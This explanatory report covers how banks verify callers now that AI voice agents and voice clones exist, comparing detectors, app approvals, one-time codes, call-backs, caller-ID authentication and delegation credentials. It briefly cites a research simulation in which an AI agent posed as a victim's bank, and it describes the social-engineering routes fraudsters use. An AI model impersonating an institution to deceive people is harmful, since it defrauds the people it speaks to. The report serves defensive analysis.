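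Banks have so far dealt mainly with who pays when a customer's own agent makes a mistake. New Wells Fargo terms took effect on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Under these terms, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several of the largest US banks have recently tightened their terms.

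The Wells Fargo rule covers online, mobile and business banking, and it is unclear how the bank would treat an agent that phones. The rule would work poorly for phone calls. An agent normally needs the customer's login to act online, which is at least some evidence that she gave it access, but a caller's claim to be her agent provides no such evidence.

### Products that identify AI callers

Companies that sell spoof detection have started to offer it for managing AI callers too. Reality Defender sells one speech assessment for both purposes. A bank can use the result in a fraud review, together with voiceprints, account history and data about the caller's device, or to decide whether an AI caller goes to self-service, further checks or a human clerk. The software itself needs no voiceprint, and an uncertain result goes to whatever review the bank has chosen. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes,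 social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have also added continuous detection of fraud and AI agents during calls.

Reality Defender says that every AI caller has a synthetic voice, whether stock or cloned, and that its software detects both kinds. Each client's own rules determine whether the caller is welcome. A bank can therefore use the product to learn that it is probably talking to a machine, but not whose machine it is, so "identification" overstates what the product does. The change is mostly in how the bank uses the result.

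Little evidence has been published. Reality Defender cites a bank where its software covered more than 2.4 million calls in 2025, found about 1,010 synthetic voices, and sent results to about 600 frontline staff. That is about 0.04% of calls, compared with the 0.33% that Pindrop reported among its own customers in 2024. The two companies' clients may differ, or one detector may be stricter than the other.

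The low number suggests that the software raises few false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would have flagged about 24,000 genuine calls. Unless someone removed mistakes before counting, its actual rate can't have been much above 0.04%, even if every finding was wrong. The staff would have seen fewer than two alerts each on average, which is manageable but gives them little practice handling one.

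The case doesn't show how many synthetic callers the software missed, or how many of the 1,010 were fraudsters, legitimate AI agents or people with disabilities. Those figures matter more to a bank that wants to admit some AI callers and stop others. Outside testers could place calls using several current agents, including GPT-Live and Gemini, include calls from people who use speech synthesizers, and report the results separately for each group.

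### Agents that answer for the institution

Institutions also use voice agents to answer their own phones. Amazon Connect, a call-centre product, offers agents that can hold a spoken conversation and carry out customer-service tasks. AWS's *Amazon Connect adds new generative text-to-speech voices and expands to new regions* (2026) announced nine more voices in March, in English, French, German and Italian, and described agents that adjust their replies to a customer's tone. In May, Amazon withdrew Connect's Voice ID, which checked callers' voices, so a company that relied on it could lose that check and add a voice agent in the same spring. Colliander reports that large US banks are also building their own AI assistants.

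When an AI agent answers a call, no clerk is there to notice that a voice sounds odd, though this may matter little because listeners in experiments were poor at telling cloned voices from real ones. Software can also apply the same checks to every call without getting tired or giving in to an impatient customer. But it will repeat any mistake in those checks on every call, and a fraudster with an agent can make many calls. It is safer to keep the decision to release money outside the conversation. OpenAI gives developers a narrower rule in its telephone documentation, which is not to treat the caller details that arrive with a call as authorisation.

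The bank's own synthetic voice might also interfere with the detector. If a customer uses a speakerphone, her microphone can pick up some of what the bank's agent says and send it back. Phones remove most of this echo, but a sensitive detector could react to what is left. A bank could check for this with a few test calls before it connects the voice agent to the detector.

Customers face a similar problem when they receive calls. In the bank scam that Fang and colleagues simulated, the agent claimed to work for the victim's bank. An artificial voice was once a good reason to hang up on such a call. It is a weaker reason if the customer's real bank also uses voice agents, and a detector on her phone would flag both the bank and the scammer. She can still hang up and dial the number on her card, which works whether the caller was human or not.

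Eventually a customer's AI agent will call a bank's AI agent, if this isn't happening already. Both voices will be synthetic and both sides may know it, so a spoof detector wouldn't provide useful information. The bank's agent would still have to establish that the customer sent the caller and what she authorized it to do.

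## Other ways to establish who is calling

A bank that no longer trusts the voice can check something the caller has or knows, check the number the call comes from, or contact the customer another way to confirm the call. A cloned voice doesn't directly help a fraudster pass any of these checks. But the checks have other weaknesses, and most also shut out some honest callers.

| Check | What passing it shows | What it leaves open | Who may be unable to use it |
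|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the bank's app | Someone with the customer's unlocked phone agreed | Whether a fraudster talked the customer into it | Customers without a smartphone |
| Code sent by text | Someone received a message at the customer's number | Whether that person passed it on | Customers without mobile coverage |
| Security question | The caller knows a fact about the customer | Whether the fact is still secret | Customers who forget their answers |
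| Authenticated number | The caller's phone company vouches for the number | Who is speaking | Many callers from abroad or on older networks |
| Call back | Someone answered at a number already on file | Whether that person is the customer | Customers who have lost their phone |
| Code word | The caller knows an agreed secret | Whether anyone has revealed it | People who forget it under stress |
| Second approver | Two people agreed to a payment | Whether both relied on the same false story | People with nobody to ask |

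### Confirmation on the customer's phone

While the caller waits, a clerk can send a request to the bank's app on the customer's phone. The customer unlocks her phone and approves the request, and the app replies with a digital signature made with a secret key stored on the phone. The signature is strong evidence that someone holding the phone approved a request, but weaker evidence that this person is the caller.

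NIST, the US standards agency, no longer accepts a bare "approve" button. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describe attackers who sent so many requests that a user might approve one just to stop the annoyance. The user must now transfer a code between the two channels, for example by typing into the app a number that the clerk reads out. That ties the approval to the call, but a fraudster who is also talking to the customer can pass the number along. NIST therefore doesn't count any typed code as phishing-resistant, its term for a method that protects users even when they believe an impostor.

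Passkeys do meet that standard. A passkey is a login key that works only for the web address where the customer created it, so a fake site can't obtain a login that the real bank would accept. But a phone call has no web address for the software to check. A passkey can still protect a call indirectly if the customer uses it to sign in to the bank's app and calls from there, because the bank then knows whose account is open before anyone speaks.

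The wording of the approval request matters too. For online payments, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires banks to show the customer the amount and the payee, and to make each approval valid only for those details. A customer who thinks she is cancelling a fraudulent payment would then see that she is sending €9,000 to a stranger. Seeing these details does not protect a victim who believes the caller's story and wants to pay.

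For customers without a smartphone, NIST also accepts a small device that displays one-time codes, or a printed card with a list of codes that each work once. A customer can read a code from the card over any landline. She might also read it to a fraudster, just as she might with a code sent by text message. But the fraudster has to get the code from her, whereas the secret it replaces may have leaked years ago.

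Lost phones are a harder problem because customers often call the bank about them, and an impostor can easily claim to have lost one. The account's security then depends on how the bank checks the caller's identity before registering a new phone. If a bank requires an app for transfers but lets callers replace the app by giving a date of birth, the app adds very little protection.

### One-time codes and security questions

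One-time codes are hard to guess. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the method must be disabled, so a guesser's chance is about 1 in 10,000. The code must also expire within ten minutes. In practice, a criminal can get the code more easily by persuading the customer to read it out or by taking over her phone number.

Codes sent over the phone network are the only authentication method NIST classes as "restricted". An agency that uses them must accept the risk, warn its users, offer an unrestricted alternative and have a plan for replacing them. NIST also recommends checking for a recent SIM change or a transfer of the number to another phone company before sending a code. Those signs don't prove fraud, since honest customers also change phones, but they are a good reason to ask for another proof of identity.

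Security questions need no equipment, which helps explain why they are still used. The answers are often in stolen databases or known to relatives. NIST forbids services from asking security questions when users choose a password.

The banks' best argument for voiceprints is that the security questions they replaced are worse. Fraudsters passed those questions 53% of the time in Pindrop's data, so a bank that goes back to them may become less secure. Suppose, for illustration, that one fraudster in five can make a usable clone of the customer's voice and that 60% of clones pass, a rate within the range Hong and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Then 12% of fraudsters would pass the voice check, compared with 53% who pass the questions. The questions would stop more fraudsters only if more than about 88% of them had a usable clone.

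The argument is much weaker against a bank that asks for both a voiceprint and security answers. If the two checks were independent, only about 6% of the fraudsters in the example would pass both (12% × 53%). The true figure would probably be higher, because a criminal who has prepared a clone has probably also looked up the answers. The argument is weaker still against a bank that replaces the voiceprint with approval in an app, or with a card for those who need one. A bank should therefore have the replacement working, including for customers without smartphones, before it switches off the voiceprint.

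### Authentication of the calling number

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is known as spoofing the caller ID. North American phone companies try to prevent this with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network signs the number digitally, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes three levels of assurance in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

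| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad |

An A-level call from the number a bank has on file gives the bank some evidence that the call came from the customer's line, but no new information about the voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that the system examines only routing data, so it can't determine whether a call is a scam or whether an AI will speak. Google's Call for Me feature places calls from the user's own number, so an AI caller could legitimately receive an A.

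Coverage is still poor. The system works only on internet-based networks, and a call that crosses an older network on the way can lose its signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed and 33.8% had an A. The share of signed calls had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before recovering. TransNexus sells software for the system and takes its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Coverage also varies widely by phone company. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US companies was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A bank that treated unsigned calls as suspicious would mostly be penalising customers for their choice of phone company.

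The A itself is not fully reliable. In 2024 the phone company Lingo Telecom gave A-level signatures to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried a clone of President Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the numbers were legitimate. The company later paid a $1 million penalty. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Not all of these ratings were necessarily errors, because a B does not certify the number and can be correct on a spoofed call.

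A bank also can't work out from a sample of spoofed calls how much an A should increase its trust in an ordinary call. TransNexus's figures come closer. Robocalls, meaning automated calls of any kind, made up 3.2% of all calls in August and 1.6% of those with an A. An A therefore roughly halved the odds that a call was a robocall, which makes it useful as one signal among several but not proof of identity. Many robocalls are legal, and few impostors calling a bank are robocallers, so the figure may not apply to bank fraud.

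In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three levels into its rules, require phone companies to block unsigned internet calls in most cases, and ban them from deliberately routing calls over older networks that strip the signature. Stricter rules could make it harder for disabled callers to get through. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam.

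### Calling back, code words and second approvers

Calling back is probably the best check that needs no new technology. The clerk hangs up and dials the number in the bank's records, or the customer hangs up and dials the number on her card. A false caller ID no longer helps the fraudster, because the network connects the new call to whoever holds the number. The check fails if the fraudster controls the customer's line or has already got the bank to change its records. A bank can reduce the second risk by refusing to rely on a recently changed number.

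The same habit protects families. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to all kinds of impostor scams in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the criminals most often made contact by automated text. Families therefore need a rule that covers messages as well as calls.

A code word is a secret that relatives or colleagues agree on in person and ask for when a request seems odd. Cloning a grandson's voice doesn't reveal a word he has never said in public. Unlike the whispering tasks that researchers have tried as challenges, a code word remains useful as speech synthesis improves. But it stops working once somebody tells it to a fraudster, and a frightened grandparent may forget to ask for it. The case for code words seems to rest more on this reasoning than on trials with real families. If nobody remembers the word, a shared memory can serve the same purpose,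 provided it has never appeared online.

For large payments, a company can require a second person to approve. This helps only if that person checks independently. Suppose an impostor fools each of two approvers 20% of the time. If they check separately, he fools both 4% of the time, but if the second trusts the first, he still fools both 20% of the time. In the Fideuram fraud, the finance department paid because the chairman told it to, so another signature from someone who trusted him would have added little. A second approver who called the law firm on a number from its public website might have stopped the fraud.

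A delay gives the other checks time to work and the victim time to think, though it doesn't identify anybody. It also improves the odds of stopping money that has already left. But some honest payments are urgent, such as the deposit on a house. A bank can limit the harm by delaying only large payments to new recipients, though people who live alone and have no second approver would then rely on the delay more than others.

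### Watermarks in synthetic speech

A speech generator can mark everything it produces with a watermark, a faint hidden pattern that software with the right key can detect. A watermark would be good evidence that a machine produced the speech, but its absence means almost nothing, because a fraudster can use an open cloning model and leave the watermark out.

The phone line makes watermarks even harder to preserve. A landline cuts off any part of a watermark above 4,000 Hz, and codecs discard the inaudible detail where designers would like to hide one. Designers can train a watermark to survive compression, but a test on MP3 files is weak evidence about a phone call, because the landline codec distorts speech much more. Neural codecs are harder to survive because they rebuild the speech instead of storing a reduced copy of it. If the speech is played through a loudspeaker, the room and the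 microphone also alter the sound.

Watermarks may be most useful for recognising honest agents. A supplier that wants banks to identify its calls has no reason to remove the mark, and a bank could send marked calls to a suitable queue. But a spoken "I am an AI assistant" would identify the call just as well, and it remains intelligible through every codec.

### Rules on voice as proof of identity

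NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025), which are mandatory only for government systems, ban voiceprints. They still allow biometrics such as faces and fingerprints, but agencies that use these must also offer an alternative without biometrics.

Better voice matching alone wouldn't solve the problem. NIST requires biometric systems to accept no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors, but the test uses people who don't try to imitate the target. The verifier that Hong and colleagues tested was equally strict, and it still accepted many of their voice clones.

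European law is more permissive. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires two independent factors for most online payments, chosen from something the customer knows, has or is. The 2018 regulation requires a biometric factor to have a "very low probability" of accepting the wrong person, but sets no figure. The European Banking Authority included voice recognition in its 2019 list of acceptable biometric factors. A European bank may therefore use voice as a factor, which a US federal agency may not, if the bank can show that its system meets the standard. It is doubtful that a voiceprint system can still do so against current clones, and a bank would need test results to argue that it does.

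The directive also has a gap for phone banking. Its preamble states that telephone orders don't need the same protection as payments made through electronic platforms. A customer who pays online may therefore have to pass two checks, while one who phones a clerk to make the same payment faces whatever checks the bank chooses.

### Rules on AI callers

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to consumers that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, a ruling that took effect on 8 February 2024, confirmed that this covers AI voices and voice clones. Callers need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and a few exempt cases, and must state at the start who is responsible for the call. The FCC refused to make an exception for technology claimed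 to be as good as a live agent.

The FCC's ruling does not require callers to disclose that a voice is artificial. It covers calls to consumers, so it regulates a bank's agent that phones a customer but generally not a customer's agent that phones a bank. It probably covers live voice conversion, because its wording includes any technology that resembles a real person's voice. However, the FCC reasons that cloned speech is artificial because "a person is not speaking", and this does not fit voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes the sound of their voice.

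Lawyers may also disagree about whether a cloned-voice call to a single victim is legally a robocall. The Congressional Research Service writes that it isn't unless the caller also used an automatic dialler, while the FCC treats an artificial voice as sufficient by itself. The FCC's reading seems right, since the Act lists the two as alternatives. But a rule about consent won't deter a criminal who is already committing fraud.

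Since then, some US proposals have sought to tighten the rules on AI calls and another to loosen them. In September 2024 the government published a further FCC proposal, under the same title as the ruling, to define AI-generated calls and add transparency requirements. The QUIET Act, a House of Representatives bill still pending in May 2026, would make callers disclose that a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the political group Club for Growth asked the FCC in August 2026 to let political organisations call mobile phones with AI voices without consent. An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

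From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A bank clerk is a person, so the duty seems to cover a customer's agent that calls a bank as well as a bank's agent that calls a customer. The article also requires companies that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a machine-readable form.

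### Proof that an agent acts for the customer

Banks already let a customer sign a form that authorizes a relative to deal with her account, and they record what the relative may do. An AI agent needs a similar authorization that takes seconds to set up, covers one task and expires automatically.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed three linked digital credentials, building on the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user allows the agent to do. An institution can check all three before it acts and later show who authorised what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, similarly has online shoppers sign a record of what an agent may buy.

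These designs rely on computers exchanging the credentials as data, which an ordinary phone call can't easily do. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. An agent reading two digits a second would need 77 seconds to read it out, and one misheard digit would make it invalid. The signature could instead travel with the call, as the number's signature does in STIR/SHAKEN, but nearly half of US calls still arrive without a STIR/SHAKEN signature.

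A short code that refers to a permission stored at the bank would be more practical. The customer opens the app, chooses "let an assistant dispute one card charge today", and gives the code to her agent, which enters it on the keypad. The bank looks up the permission and refuses anything outside it. If the agent leaks the code, whoever gets it can dispute only one charge. Since an agent may spend half an hour on hold, the bank would have to let the code last longer than NIST's ten-minute limit or ask for it at the start of the call.

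No bank seems to have announced such a system for its phone line. Wells Fargo's terms for online agents assign liability for losses but don't include a check of the agent's authority. The method now used on the phone is Call for Me's, in which the agent hands the call to its user when the bank asks for proof of identity.
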